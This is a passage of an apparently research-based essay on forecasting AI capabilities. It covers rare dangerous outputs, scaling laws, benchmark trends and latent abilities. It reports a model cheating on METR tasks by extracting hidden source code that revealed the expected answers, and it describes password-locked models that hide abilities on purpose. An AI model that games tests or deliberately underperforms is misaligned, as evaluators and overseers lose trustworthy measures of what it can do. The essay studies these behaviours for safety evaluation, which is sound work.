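As a simplified example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces this figure by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the next values are 6.1 and 4.1, which means that the worst query in 10,000 would produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator who had seen no instance of the behaviour in 1,000 queries would therefore have good reason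 to expect it after release.

The danger can also be spread over many queries. If query i has probability p_i of producing a dangerous output, the chance of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). This extends the formula for repeated attempts to cases where the chance of success varies. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one dangerous output is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

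Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for safety than forecasts that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones.

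They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those companies use to turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model's choice on a multiple-choice question also may not match what it would do with real tools.

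The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators did. Attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries change. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples.

More importantly for new generations, Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of the same model over more queries (n in their formula), whereas Hu and colleagues forecast the performance of a different model from its parameter count (N in PassUntil). A developer could apply the tail method to several generations and look for a trend in a and b, but Jones and colleagues fitted their models separately and did not try this. Such a trend might also be unreliable, since elicitation probabilities depend on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and a developer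 can change those tendencies with more fine-tuning. The method can still reveal behaviours that earlier models would rarely produce. If it shows that the current model would produce a behaviour once in ten million queries, that behaviour won't be new when the next model produces it once in a thousand.

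## Extrapolating from earlier models

Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to forecast a model not much larger than the largest they had already tested, but a developer planning a new generation may want to forecast a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power as its test models. Developers usually extrapolate the pretraining loss of small models to the planned computing power, then convert the forecast loss into a task score using the relation between loss and scores in existing models. Loss forecasts have been accurate when the training method stayed the same. The conversion is much less reliable, and forecasts of new abilities depend on it.

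### From computing power to loss

The most widely used scaling law is

L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here L is the pretraining loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five letters are constants, which researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. The term a/p^i is the extra loss from limited parameters, and b/d^k is the extra loss from limited text. The constants a and b set the size of those terms, and the exponents i and k set how quickly they shrink as p and d grow.

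The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to p × d, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the loss above e is proportional to c^(−ik/(i+k)), where c is the computing power. If i and k are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the loss above e. If e is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.7, the next three tenfold increases reduce the loss to 2.41, 2.20 and 2.05.

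Fitting the constants is hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than text, and as a result early language models had too little training. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Other researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that mostly affect small models, such as how to count parameters and how to tune hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, like the size of each adjustment).

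Lourie and colleagues found that hyperparameter tuning matters more than the other details. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they saw no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to show one. With 64 they could see a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

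Small models need many attempts because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts at the smallest size would therefore have only about a 28% chance (1 − 0.921^4) of including one that good. A researcher who stopped after four would mostly be measuring bad settings, and might conclude that small models follow no scaling law.

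Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude, but forecasts for much larger models depend increasingly on e, and their estimates of e varied greatly from one sample of runs to another. They also compared two designs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When they fitted a separate e for each design, the law implied that one design would eventually overtake the other. When they assumed a shared e, the law implied that it never would. Both forecasts used the same runs, so the result depended on an assumption that they could not test with small models.

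### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI had more success in 2023. Its GPT-4 technical report describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it, and the forecast was highly accurate. The loss measured how well GPT-4 predicted the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

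OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval's Python problems. It assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, would fall as a power law in compute, which is essentially the assumption behind PassUntil. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published its forecast for the third-easiest group, which was again accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

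OpenAI left out the hardest problems because it could not estimate very low pass rates. It restricted the method to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast was an achievement, but it only covered improvement on problems that earlier models could already sometimes solve. It excluded the problems on which earlier models scored zero, and the argument against prediction is about those problems.

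The same report describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which GPT-4 reversed the trend among earlier models. The task came from a competition to find tasks that larger models do worse on. It asks whether someone made a good decision given what they knew at the time. For example, a man pays $10 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. His decision was good, but a model that judges by the outcome will call it bad. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. The earlier scores were well above zero and moved consistently in one direction, yet a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail badly.

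### From loss to task scores

Forecasters usually go through the loss because it is a better guide to task scores than size or computing power alone. If one model has more parameters and another has read more text, but both have the same loss, they tend to get similar scores. In the simplest cases, a task score y follows

y = u·exp(v·x) + w,

where x is the loss on text that the model has not trained on, and u, v and w are constants fitted to existing models.

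In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined another group's results on 46 tasks to check how often a simple relation of this kind holds. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, stayed flat and then jumped, or fell as models improved.

The 39% comes from one collection of models, and some of the irregularity may come from how researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second research group, and three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but closely followed a scaling law in the other, which gave models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models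 covered too narrow a range of losses. Better methods might therefore make more tasks predictable. But a forecaster has only the early results, and may not know whether an irregular curve comes from the task itself or from how it was tested.

The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. The researchers compared models trained on a web collection called RedPajama with models trained on another called C4. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, even though the models and their answers were the same.

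Schaeffer and colleagues identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests in a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's score depends on the probability it gives each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.05. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The loss on the right answer has improved from 2.30 to 1.61, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, an evaluator would have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer too. The same difficulty appears in Wei and colleagues' results for LaMDA, where the loss on right and wrong answers improved together before the scores jumped.

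Du and colleagues, in *Understanding emergent abilities of language models from the loss perspective* (2024), suggested defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On several benchmarks, their models performed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then started to improve, whatever the model's size. The threshold remained when they used smoother scoring methods, so coarse scoring does not seem to explain it. Once researchers know a threshold, they can predict when other models trained on similar text will cross it, but they can locate it only after at least one model has crossed it.

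Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended the idea in 2025. According to Lourie and colleagues, the study found that models with equal pretraining loss have the same capabilities if their training data is the same, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or how they split text into tokens. This is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably, because a score can jump at the same loss, say 2.0, in every model trained on the same data.

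The correspondence between loss and abilities helps researchers compare designs. If a new design reaches a given loss with less compute, they can expect it to have the same abilities as other models with that loss, even if they don't know what those abilities are. The correspondence is less useful for anticipating a new generation, which usually has a lower loss than any earlier model, so evaluators have no model with an equal loss to test. Developers also change the training data between generations, and the correspondence then no longer applies.

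### Forecasts from public models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders rarely have access to a developer's own series. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers representing general capabilities can summarise most of the differences between their scores. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into these capabilities, but Ruan and colleagues found that the relation between these numbers and the score on a particular task was similar across families.

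Ruan and colleagues assumed that this relation is S-shaped. In the simplest version, each improvement of a given size in the summary multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and each improvement multiplies the odds by four, the next four success rates are 4%, 14%, 39% and 72%. They used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform on several supposedly emergent tasks, and used simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

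This contradicts the argument against prediction, which assumes that tests of earlier models provide only their scores on the new behaviour. A general summary of a model's other skills also helps predict that behaviour. The forecaster still needs some nonzero results on the target task to fit the curve, and small errors in the fit grow as the curve is extended. If the odds in the example triple each time instead of quadrupling, the last success rate is 45% instead of 72%. The method also assumes that the relation between general skills and the target task will stay the same in future models, but a new training method can change it.

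### What pretraining loss leaves out

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss measurements for several generations of its models, which can be compared with the new abilities of each generation. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports each model's log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) on text held back from training. The table converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

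| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points. Pachocki argues that small gains will matter even more as models approach the irreducible loss, but nobody knows what that loss is for OpenAI's text.

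Loss can also stay nearly flat while capabilities improve. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A forecaster in 2023 who knew GPT-5.2's exact loss and relied on the relation between loss and scores in older models would have predicted almost no progress.

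Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes when solving a problem, and longer reasoning gives it more steps to reach a solution. Neither has to improve the prediction of existing text, which is all the pretraining loss measures. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering the model's perplexity. The score on a hard task now depends on at least the pretraining loss, the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, and the length of the reasoning, but a scaling law for pretraining covers only the loss. Users can change the length of the reasoning after the model is released.

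Pachocki himself gives pretraining a larger role. He says GPT-4 used written-out reasoning well enough to motivate the later training that produced reasoning models. On this view, the pretrained model already had abilities that OpenAI later found ways to bring out. Whether reinforcement learning can also create abilities is disputed, but either way, forecasters could not tell from the loss in 2023 how much later training would achieve.

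Loss forecasts also depend on the training recipe staying the same. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. A scaling law fitted to one recipe cannot predict a better recipe. (Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the amount of held-back text is small.)

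Comparisons between companies are even harder because they use different data and tokenizers. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and the two companies share a tokenizer.

### Trends that held in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters can avoid the problem of reinforcement learning by extrapolating test scores directly, since the scores include the effects of every training method. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The overall trend was much steadier than the ranking. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких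 исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Converting the index into METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, shows what that difference means in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. A forecaster who had used the slower rate would have predicted a sevenfold increase over a year, while the faster rate implies a nearly tenfold one.

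The time horizon became hard to measure because models became too capable for the existing tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The following month, METR (2026) could not get a robust result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the figure depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

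METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier trend was a doubling about every four months. If these second-hand figures are right, the exponential forecast held up well on tasks with checkable answers.

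### Trends that broke

Cyber capabilities improved faster than forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend too. Someone who had planned safeguards around the first estimate would have expected it to take about 27 months for models to complete tasks ten times as long. At the revised rate, it would take about 16 months.

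Progress at Anthropic also sped up. METR studied the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities on the company's own index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half of the improvement. METR gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times, for the speed-up on well-defined tasks generally.

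The next forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI research is speeding itself up, forecasts based on old trends will tend to be too low, but the fast period may not last if Anthropic was mostly catching up.

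Experts have often been too cautious as well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. People close to the research made the same mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

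Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose too quickly for any trend to be useful. It consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the software around the model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context. Only the lower figure is suitable for comparing companies' models, and a forecast of Astra's score would have been meaningless without specifying the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related criticism from independent researchers, who say that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

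### Benchmarks and real work

An accurate benchmark forecast can still mislead readers about what models can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the gain may have come from changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

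Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends implied horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

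Part of the gap comes from definitions. METR times people with general programming skill, and an expert who already knows a project might finish the same task up to ten times faster. That could reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 to about three. The remaining gap fits METR's new results on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so a trend measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

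### From the average to a particular ability

On OpenAI's research tasks, its agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. An evaluator who had correctly forecast the overall success rate would not have known which of these jobs the agents could do.

It is also hard to predict from a model's loss which capabilities it will have. Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today." He also says it wasn't clear beforehand that existing abilities would appear at the levels where they did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve.

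An average can rise smoothly even if each ability in it appears suddenly. Suppose that each of 100 abilities appears abruptly when the loss falls to its own threshold, and that the thresholds are evenly spaced. The average score then rises steadily, and a forecaster can extrapolate it perfectly. If 40 abilities have appeared and the forecaster knows that the next generation will gain ten more, then without other information, each of the 60 missing abilities has a one in six chance of being among them. Forecasting that probability for each ability earns an average Brier score of 0.139, where lower is better. Forecasting that none will appear scores 0.167, so predicting the average perfectly only slightly improves the forecasts of individual abilities.

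A forecaster can improve on one in six by knowing something about the individual abilities, such as a low but rising success rate or a close relation to skills that are already improving. For an ability with neither, the forecaster can use the average only to estimate how much change to expect. That estimate can still help a developer decide when to take precautions. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a level of perplexity that they will not go beyond until they can better understand and monitor their models. Because developers can forecast loss before a long training run, such a limit could give them lead time without anyone having to identify the ability they fear. But a limit based on perplexity alone would have given almost no warning between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models were learning to reason at length.

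## Abilities a model has but does not show

A latent ability is one that a model fails to show under ordinary testing but shows after modest elicitation, such as better prompts, some fine-tuning, tools or more attempts. Much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training, which may have created new abilities or brought out latent ones that the pretrained models already had. Latent abilities would be better for forecasters, because evaluators can find them in existing models.

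### How much elicitation adds

The first word of a model's solution can affect whether it solves the problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning usually began its solutions with "Alright". When the researchers forced the original model to begin with that word and changed nothing else, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The trained version also wrote "Wait" much more often, but forcing "Wait" into the original model's solutions at fixed points cut the success rate to 4.5%, so an evaluator who tried only forcing "Wait" would have badly underestimated the model.

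Reinforcement learning itself raised the rate to 19.3%, so one word had recovered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Some of what fine-tuning adds can be trivial. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from the chip company NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours and reported gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle collection included easy algebra and arithmetic. Before training, the model had done badly on these because it kept putting its answers in the wrong format, which would have made it look unable to do simple sums.

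A better harness can raise a model's score without any change to the model. One raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

In the AIME tests, repeated attempts made the largest difference. The original model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once when given 256 attempts at each. With a 10% chance per attempt on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them. Its chances must therefore have varied widely between problems, and its average success rate could not show which unsolved problems it was close to solving.

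### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give early warning of abilities that prompting doesn't bring out of any existing model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where every existing model scores at about chance on a task and the forecaster has to say how good a model must be before it starts to succeed. According to the argument against prediction, this case is hopeless.

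They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested checkpoints from throughout each training run. With ordinary prompting, accuracy stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell to some threshold, and then rose. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on examples of the task, the curve kept its shape but the rise began at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model. More examples moved it further. They described each curve by

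accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the threshold and A is how steeply accuracy rises beyond it. While L is above E, the second factor is zero and accuracy stays at B. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted all the constants together, using the results of many fine-tuning runs. Then they set D to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the threshold for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

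Suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.8. After fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, models start to succeed at a loss of 2.24. With 640 examples the threshold is 2.12, and with 64 it is 2.01. Extending the formula to the six examples in a prompt gives 1.89. If the best existing model has a loss of 2.0, it will fail when prompted, but the forecaster can expect models to start succeeding once their loss falls below 1.89.

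Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or very near chance, and used the larger models to check the forecasts. On all four benchmarks they tried, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the best model they needed for the forecast and the first model past the threshold.

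| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems for schoolchildren | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, these forecasts would give a useful lead time of about 6 to 13 months. But a new generation can easily use more than four times the compute of the last one.

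The result is direct evidence that models scoring zero on a task can still be used to predict when the score will rise. The zeros themselves are uninformative, but the same models score above zero after fine-tuning. Coarse scoring does not explain the thresholds, since Snell and colleagues still found them on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous measure.

The evidence is thin, however. Larger models were already known to manage all four tasks, so the tests could show whether the method got the threshold right but not whether it also predicts abilities that never appear. The only real forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored at most 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this prediction because the largest LLaMA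 2 model had 70 billion.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026. It would be harder now, because the method uses pretraining loss to summarise how capable a model is, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly in their post-training. Snell and colleagues warned that the law might not transfer to models trained in other ways, or to agents that must combine many skills. Even changing the pretraining text moves the threshold, which Berti and colleagues call unexpected and crucial. In one such case, the method correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA would start to succeed on MMLU before the first.

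Snell and colleagues also do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change inside the network that more pretraining would have caused anyway. The forecast can work in either case. Similarly, direct selection for citrate use showed what *E. coli* could evolve, but not how much of the trait was already in place.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

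Evaluators usually can't tell how much their elicitation has missed, because they don't know what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by studying models whose abilities they had hidden on purpose. They trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with the models' score when given the password. These models stand in for any model whose abilities don't show up under ordinary prompts, including one that deliberately does badly on a test.

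Fine-tuning on a small number of good worked answers recovered most of the hidden ability. A single answer was often enough when answers were long, as in programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Worked answers from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. An evaluator may therefore need good examples of only part of an ability. Examples from subjects where nothing was hidden helped much less.

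Poor examples worked much less well. When the worked answers came from a weaker, error-prone model, the locked models overtook it but often stopped far short of their real ability, however many answers they were trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens any conclusion drawn from such a test. The problem is worst for abilities that no person or model has yet shown, which concern forecasters most, because there may be nobody who can demonstrate them.

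Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but only when the model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one.

Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy task, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it during later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained their models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to recover.

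### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

The way reinforcement learning works suggests that it should mostly strengthen what a model can already do. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, for example 16, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If 4 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and those 4 score above it. If none is right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts is about 15% for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, but only 0.16% for one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore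 give no signal to learn from.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions of them after reinforcement learning. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. With one attempt the trained models did better, but as k grew the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME, base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely and added no fundamentally new ones.

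Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern on their 120 problems, although the base model only drew level. These are the percentages that each model solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

With so many attempts, a model could reach correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly. On AIME it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in programming,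 where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So guessing doesn't explain the result, though the AIME sample is tiny.

Other comparisons gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that a base model got wrong with its most likely answer and a trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that across the benchmarks it examined, more questions lost a verified solution after reinforcement learning than gained one.

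The main reply is that these training runs were too short, or the wrong kind, to create new abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually beat the base model. Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, did train for much longer, but they report only average performance on single attempts, so their results don't show whether the original model would have found the same solutions with more tries. On some of the harder puzzles, their model made little progress even after the long training, which they attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that a short run mostly taught the model the right answer format, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, which is a real improvement in reasoning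 but not necessarily a new ability.

A better case for creation is that reinforcement learning can build a long solution out of short ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It will get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably fail in all of 256 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem about a third of the time. An evaluator who had tried the base model 256 times would probably conclude that training created the ability, but one who had tried it 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen the ability before training. On problems like this, much of the disagreement is about how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that the base model lacks an ability.

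Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used reinforcement learning to train a model on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could then handle more numbers than it had trained on, and sums with structures it had not seen. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. When models had first seen worked examples of two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the models could do each part alone. This last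 result conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

Tests with many attempts may also miss part of what training adds. Zhang and colleagues had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's preferred word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened about 4% of the time. On single attempts, the hybrid achieved 90.5% of the gain from training. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, about six percentage points more than either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore helped more than its own results over many attempts suggested. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this proves there was any solution the base model could not have produced.

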